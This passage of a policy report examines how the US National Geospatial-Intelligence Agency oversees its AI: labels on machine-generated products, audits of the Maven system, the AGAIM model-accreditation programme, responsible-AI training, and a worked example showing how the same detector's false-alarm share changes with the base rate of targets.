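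NGA's labelling of AI-generated products is its clearest match with a specific question in the Framework. Whitworth said the agency now puts a template reading "machine-generated GEOINT" around every intelligence product that AI generates. The template includes a matrix that shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product or both. He suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 IC elements to do this routinely, and said commanders, the Secretary of Defense and the President need the information to assess the product and ask further questions.

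An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the labels are also "auto-generated based on included information". The agency would not release a picture of the template or the full text of the labels.

Under its transparency heading, ODNI has staff decide how to mark outputs as AI-generated, and ICD 505 now requires notice to recipients, with some exceptions. The label appears to satisfy both. It is more informative than a generic warning because it distinguishes a machine's interpretation of an image, which calls for more caution, from a human's analysis that a machine only sent out. It is uncertain how far the label helps answer ODNI's other question, "How do you know this?" A good answer would include the model's error rate on similar images, which the public description doesn't mention. Automated labeling could also repeat a mistake if the information in the product wrongly recorded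 a human's involvement.

The label also seems to conflict with Whitworth's call for humility. He described the labelled products as "100 percent machine-generated" and untouched by human hands, but he also said a human may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and navigation safety, the three missions by which he defines NGA's work. The Framework would permit both approaches, since the need for a human depends on the assessed risk. NGA would need a rule for deciding which products can go out unchecked, and Whitworth did not describe one.

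His account was also about finished products. A commander who sees a detection in the Maven Smart System might not see the same label, even if NGA's model produced the detection.

### What inspectors and critics have found

The inspectors general of NGA and the Pentagon jointly evaluated Maven and issued a classified report on 10 February 2026. According to NGA OIG's public summary, which is largely favourable, NGA has made significant progress in fielding Maven in accordance with Pentagon policies. But the evaluators also found that NGA had no formal process for prioritising, standardising or sustaining Maven's current and future AI capabilities. They recommended a documented process with milestones, a sustainment plan and a procedure for handling users' requests.

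That finding is relevant to the Framework's headings on versions and stewardship, because an agency without such a process may struggle to show who decided to change or keep a model. But the evaluators measured NGA against Pentagon policy, and the summary does not discuss ODNI's ethics documents, error rates or harm from any particular detection. The page for the DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* lists its single recommendation as open. (DoW is the Department of War, the Pentagon's new secondary name.) On 29 June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general notified NGA's director and others of a review of such open recommendations, the *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026).

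The transfer of the Maven Smart System has also drawn criticism. Feinberg argued that program-of-record status would bring rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability, but a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that such a hurried transition probably left security flaws, a risk that NGA had judged as authorizing official. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also thought the timetable was aggressive. She saw a case for the change, because the armed services start organising training and maintenance only once a system is a program of record, but she worried that more structure could stifle a system that had done well with very little.

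The former official thought the system's purpose mattered more. The official said that a tool that suggests targets for people to review is fundamentally different from a platform that commanders use to direct attacks. The same NGA detection could be used in either, but an error would have very different consequences in each.

### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy and the GAO report

The Pentagon has its own programme, Responsible AI, for putting its 2020 principles into practice. A 2022 plan set out 64 lines of effort, with CDAO in the lead and each military service or agency responsible for its own share. In January 2026 the department issued a new AI strategy that put speed first and called for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing. According to *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO),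 the strategy also changed Responsible AI. It called for models to be free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and for objectivity to be a primary criterion for buying them.

NGA has to satisfy both the strategy and ODNI's Principles, which both call for objectivity. The law is the main limit on what a model may do under the strategy, but under the Framework staff also ask whether a lawful use is worth its risks and whether they need AI at all.

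GAO's report, published on 14 October 2026, found problems in how CDAO coordinates and staffs Responsible AI. The department's working council on the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped to solve. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. As of February 2026 the responsible AI office had filled three of its ten authorised positions, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A month later Feinberg assigned CDAO the administration, oversight and support of the Maven Smart System.

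GAO also asked ten components of the department about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirements for their chosen case matched the Responsible AI tenets, and that three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs. These answers cannot be attributed to NGA. GAO mentions Maven as an example of what military AI does, in almost the same words as NGA's web page, but that passage does not assess NGA's safeguards or show that NGA was one of the ten.

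GAO recommended that CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. Better coordination could help NGA apply the Pentagon's principles to Maven, but the two recommendations to CDAO would not require NGA to show how it applies ODNI's principles.

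## NGA's accreditation of AI models and its training in responsible use

The quality of Maven's detections depends on the models that make them. NGA runs a programme, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM, pronounced "A-game"), to review how developers build and test such models. It also runs a course, GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT), for the people who write and use the software.

### What AGAIM evaluates

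Whitworth announced AGAIM as a pilot on 30 August 2024. A few days later, NGA (2024) defined accreditation as an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". Reviewers therefore look at how a team built and tested its model. If a company offered a model that finds aircraft, reviewers might ask where the training images came from, whether the company kept its test images separate, and how the model performed in haze. Good answers would show that the company built the model soundly, but not that an analyst should rely on it to count bombers at a particular base or that a commander should use it to pick targets.

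Whitworth similarly said that the pilot addressed "just the quality of the model" and not necessarily autonomy, and that NGA would evaluate models according to their maturity (Federal News Network, 2024).

His main reason for the pilot was that positive identification has to be right. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, he told reporters that if a model misleads the people who make that judgment, someone could have to apologize on behalf of the nation or an alliance. The journalist Erwin also quoted his warning that clever adversaries would "confound some of the training data" and some of the models' answers.

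The pilot covers both traditional computer vision and generative AI. According to Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024), it is open to the whole National System for Geospatial Intelligence, which includes the intelligence community, the military services, combatant commands, foreign partners, companies and universities. That is a wider group than either ODNI's or the Pentagon's ethics principles cover.

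NGA has limited power over this group. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that the Director of National Intelligence had delegated to him the role of functional manager for GEOINT, which put him in charge of its standards. But according to AFCEA's *Terabytes From Space* (2025), he said in September 2025 that NGA's statutory responsibility for AI standards was only to coordinate. He thought somebody had to take charge anyway, to keep bad models out of the commands and services. NGA can apparently urge a command to seek accreditation, but probably cannot stop it from using an unaccredited model.

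### From two models to an industry campaign

By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one used by NGA Maven and one developed by another member of the intelligence community. Whitworth invited the rest of the GEOINT community to apply. He also said NGA had established criteria for its own model card. In general, a model card is a short document that records what a model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it is known to fail. A good one would answer several of the Framework's questions about documentation.

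Whitworth did not want AGAIM to resemble an authority to operate, the security approval that government software needs before it can run on a network, because those take a long time to get. He preferred to train commands and services to accredit models themselves, according to ExecutiveGov's *NGA Developing AI Standards to Manage Growing Space Data* (2025). He also wanted "no hobby shops", meaning no teams building models to their own standards. These aims are in tension, because a command that accredits its own model avoids the wait but has an interest in approving it. Common criteria and occasional checks by NGA would help, though Whitworth did not describe any such checks.

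At a conference on 3 May 2026, NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, promoted the "A-GAME Computer Vision Model Accreditation Campaign", which was to run until 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). Companies could submit their algorithms to a 90-day validation process, and those that passed might gain an advantage in competing for contracts, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Markham said NGA had neither the time nor the expertise to build the most advanced models from scratch.

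Commercial models are harder to review because reviewers need to see a company's data and test records to judge how it developed a model, and companies often treat these as trade secrets. An advantage in contracting gives companies a reason to share these records, but it also encourages them to prepare their models narrowly for the test.

NGA has not named the two models it had accredited by May 2025 or released its criteria, pass marks or error rates. It also has not announced how many companies entered the 2026 campaign or how many passed. Lt. Gen. Michele H. Bredenkamp succeeded Whitworth as director in November 2025. In her written testimony to Congress in April 2026, she praised computer vision for helping analysts sort images quickly but did not mention accreditation (*Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, 2026).

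### How one model can suit one task and fail another

An example with invented numbers shows what accreditation does not settle. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of missile launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of empty image tiles, the small squares into which software divides a large picture. Two analysts each run it on 10,000 tiles. One searches a remote region where 50 tiles contain a launcher, and the other surveys an area full of military depots where 1,000 do.

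| | Remote region | Depot area |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles with a launcher | 50 | 1,000 |
| Correct alerts | about 48 | 950 |
| False alerts | about 100 | 90 |
| Share of alerts that are right | about 32% | about 91% |
| Tiles with a missed launcher | 2 or 3 | 50 |

Both analysts use the same model with the same test scores, but two in three alerts are wrong in the remote region, compared with fewer than one in ten around the depots, because launchers are rare in the remote region. The model raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the region's 9,950 empty tiles, which is about twice the number of alerts it raises on launchers. The developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent for nine in ten alerts there to be right.

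Whether 32 per cent is good enough depends on how the alerts are used. An analyst who would otherwise have to inspect 10,000 tiles now has about 147 to check, which is a great help. But if software sent the same alerts straight to people choosing targets, most of the locations they received would contain no launcher. In the depot area, by contrast, the alerts are mostly right, but the detector misses 50 launchers, which matters to anyone who needs a full count.

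Under ODNI's Framework, staff should weigh such errors and plan human checks for each use. An accreditor who sees only the model and its test records cannot do this for them, because the right choices depend on how common the object is and what the user does with an alert. NGA could partly address this problem by accrediting each model for a stated task and region and recording both on the model card. It has not disclosed whether it does so.

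The example also assumes that the two error rates are the same everywhere, but in practice they would change with snow, new camouflage or a different satellite. Even a carefully measured 95 per cent is only a rate of agreement with labels from human analysts, who can be wrong. The Penn State geographer Bacastow, in *Partnering on AI Standards in GEOINT*, argues that what experts accept as truth in intelligence work is often provisional. He thinks it is no longer enough for parts of a system to meet technical standards, and wants a measure of how well AI helps a mission succeed. He suggests a "trust-value" that compares the AI's output with a human analyst's, but has so far only sketched the idea.

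### The case for accreditation

Still, neither analyst in the example could do that arithmetic without reliable error rates, which come from sound testing. If AGAIM makes developers measure these rates properly and record them, users will be much better able to judge their own cases.

A common standard also saves work. Ten commands that want the same ship detector could rely on one thorough review for the basics, instead of each testing it or taking the seller's word. Each could then concentrate on how well the detector suits its own waters and decisions. NGA expects accreditation to speed up adoption, help organisations use one another's models and show developers what to improve. Its experience with accreditation should also help the intelligence community write the object-detector testing standards that Congress ordered in 2025.

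The main risk is that people, such as busy buyers, will take "accredited" to mean "approved". SpaceNews wrote that companies benefit because accredited systems "are considered vetted for operational use", which goes well beyond NGA's own definition.

### Rubinstein's strategy and the GREAT courses

NGA's first chief of responsible AI, Anna Rubinstein, recognised that judging models one at a time would not be enough. One model can serve 100 uses, she said, and one use can draw on 100 models. Rubinstein had directed testing for Maven as a contractor before she took the post in 2023. She described her strategy in DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly*. It has four parts:

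- training people, which is the purpose of GREAT;
- assuring the quality of AI at scale;
- helping individual programmes identify and share good practice;
- setting policies for high-risk uses.

AGAIM, which NGA announced a few months later, fits best under quality assurance. The questions raised by the detector example mostly fall under the policies on high-risk uses, and NGA has published much less about those policies.

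GREAT's course for developers began in April 2024, and its course for users began that May. Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory and In-Q-Tel Labs helped create the training. The lessons roughly follow the life of an AI system, from setting requirements through data and models to deployment. Rubinstein wanted to show practitioners what ethical principles mean in their daily work, because it is harder to know whether AI is unbiased than to call for unbiased AI.

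The training ends with an exercise in which each student joins a red team, a group that looks for a system's weaknesses. Colleagues bring the team a model that worries them, and the team works on the problem over three rounds, each with a plot twist. The format suits the subject because new facts can make a choice that looked safe in the first round look careless later. The same happens in real projects, and the Framework calls for staff to return to its questions as a system changes.

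Everyone who takes the certification is asked to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. Signing makes it harder for them to claim ignorance later. But NGA has not published the pledge's text or described any penalty for breaking it, so the pledge is a weaker safeguard than the exercise.

In June 2024 the course was compulsory for everyone in NGA's data and digital innovation directorate and optional for all other staff. Rubinstein gave priority to those who worked most directly with AI. An analyst in another directorate could therefore rely on a model's detections every day without taking the user course. Rubinstein and her colleagues planned to turn the training into a formal certification and to let other organisations run their own accredited versions.

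Rubinstein has since left for the defence company Anduril, where she directs AI and autonomy testing, according to INSA's *Dr. Anna Rubinstein*. NGA reorganised in 2025, so a rule tied to one directorate may no longer describe who must attend. According to Novelly's *Want to join NGA?* (2026), Bredenkamp said in May 2026 that she wanted every employee to have "AI literacy tools", and current staff were getting new training by June. NGA has not said publicly whether GREAT is now compulsory for all of them. General AI literacy would be a more modest goal than GREAT's, since an employee can learn to use a chatbot well without learning how to challenge a faulty detector.

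### The Chief AI Officer

NGA appointed Mark Munsell as its first Chief AI Officer in late October 2024, according to *Mark Munsell Appointed NGA Chief AI Officer* (Jamison, 2024). He also kept his job as head of the data and digital innovation directorate. NGA announced that he would govern AI through AGAIM and GREAT, list the agency's AI projects, and recommend new ones.

Munsell thus both promoted AI and checked its use. He called the first role his "strong hand" and the second, which covered testing and responsible use, his "check hand", according to Defense Daily's *NGA’s Munsell Aligning CAIO Efforts Against Agency’s AI Goals*. Combining the roles lets one official fix a problem before money and reputations depend on a project. It also means that the official who might halt a project may have recommended it.

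AFCEA's *Greater Emphasis on AI at NGA* (2025) reported that NGA divided the leadership of its AI work among three people in March 2025, with Munsell as director of AI standards. The other two took charge of AI programmes and of AI's use in missions, so different people were responsible for standards and for buying. Michelle Aten, who had founded the CIA's first computer vision programme, became Chief AI Officer that October, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Michelle Aten* (2026). The post is now in the office of the chief information officer, according to a USAJOBS job notice.

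### Which ethics guidance NGA cites

Neither NGA's 2024 release on AGAIM nor its announcement of Munsell's appointment names ODNI's Principles or Framework. Whitworth hoped the pilot would become a "pathfinder for DoD and larger IC", according to Breaking Defense. This suggests he wanted other intelligence agencies to follow AGAIM's example, but it isn't evidence that AGAIM's criteria came from ODNI.

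NGA's 2024 release presented GREAT as "in line with Department of Defense guidance on ethical AI", while its website cites only "national guidance". Munsell told DefenseScoop that NGA had set up a responsible AI team because the White House and the Department of Defense had said it should. He did not mention ODNI.

Rubinstein may have had both the Pentagon's and ODNI's AI principles in mind when she spoke of AI that is "transparent and unbiased, and governable and equitable". "Governable" is one of the Pentagon's five principles, "transparent" is in the title of one of ODNI's six, and "equitable" is in both lists.

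The content of the programmes fits ODNI's documents well. AGAIM examines testing, which the Framework requires before deployment, and GREAT trains the people who must apply ethical principles, as ODNI wanted agencies to do. But the Pentagon also asks for tested AI and for personnel who understand it, so one cannot tell from the resemblance which text NGA's staff worked from.

NGA cooperated early on with the Director of National Intelligence's AI initiative, Augmenting Intelligence Using Machines, according to AFCEA. Its Chief AI Officer sits on the intelligence community's council of chief AI officers, which coordinates guidance on AI risks. These ties give NGA officials every opportunity to know the 2020 documents, but the blank template of NGA's model card would be better evidence of whether they used them. NGA could publish the template without revealing anything about a classified model.

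In May 2026, Bredenkamp said NGA was finalising a "blueprint" for its use of AI that would include more mature governance and align with the Pentagon's speed-first AI strategy, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). Bredenkamp added that humans would remain in the loop on the most important decisions.
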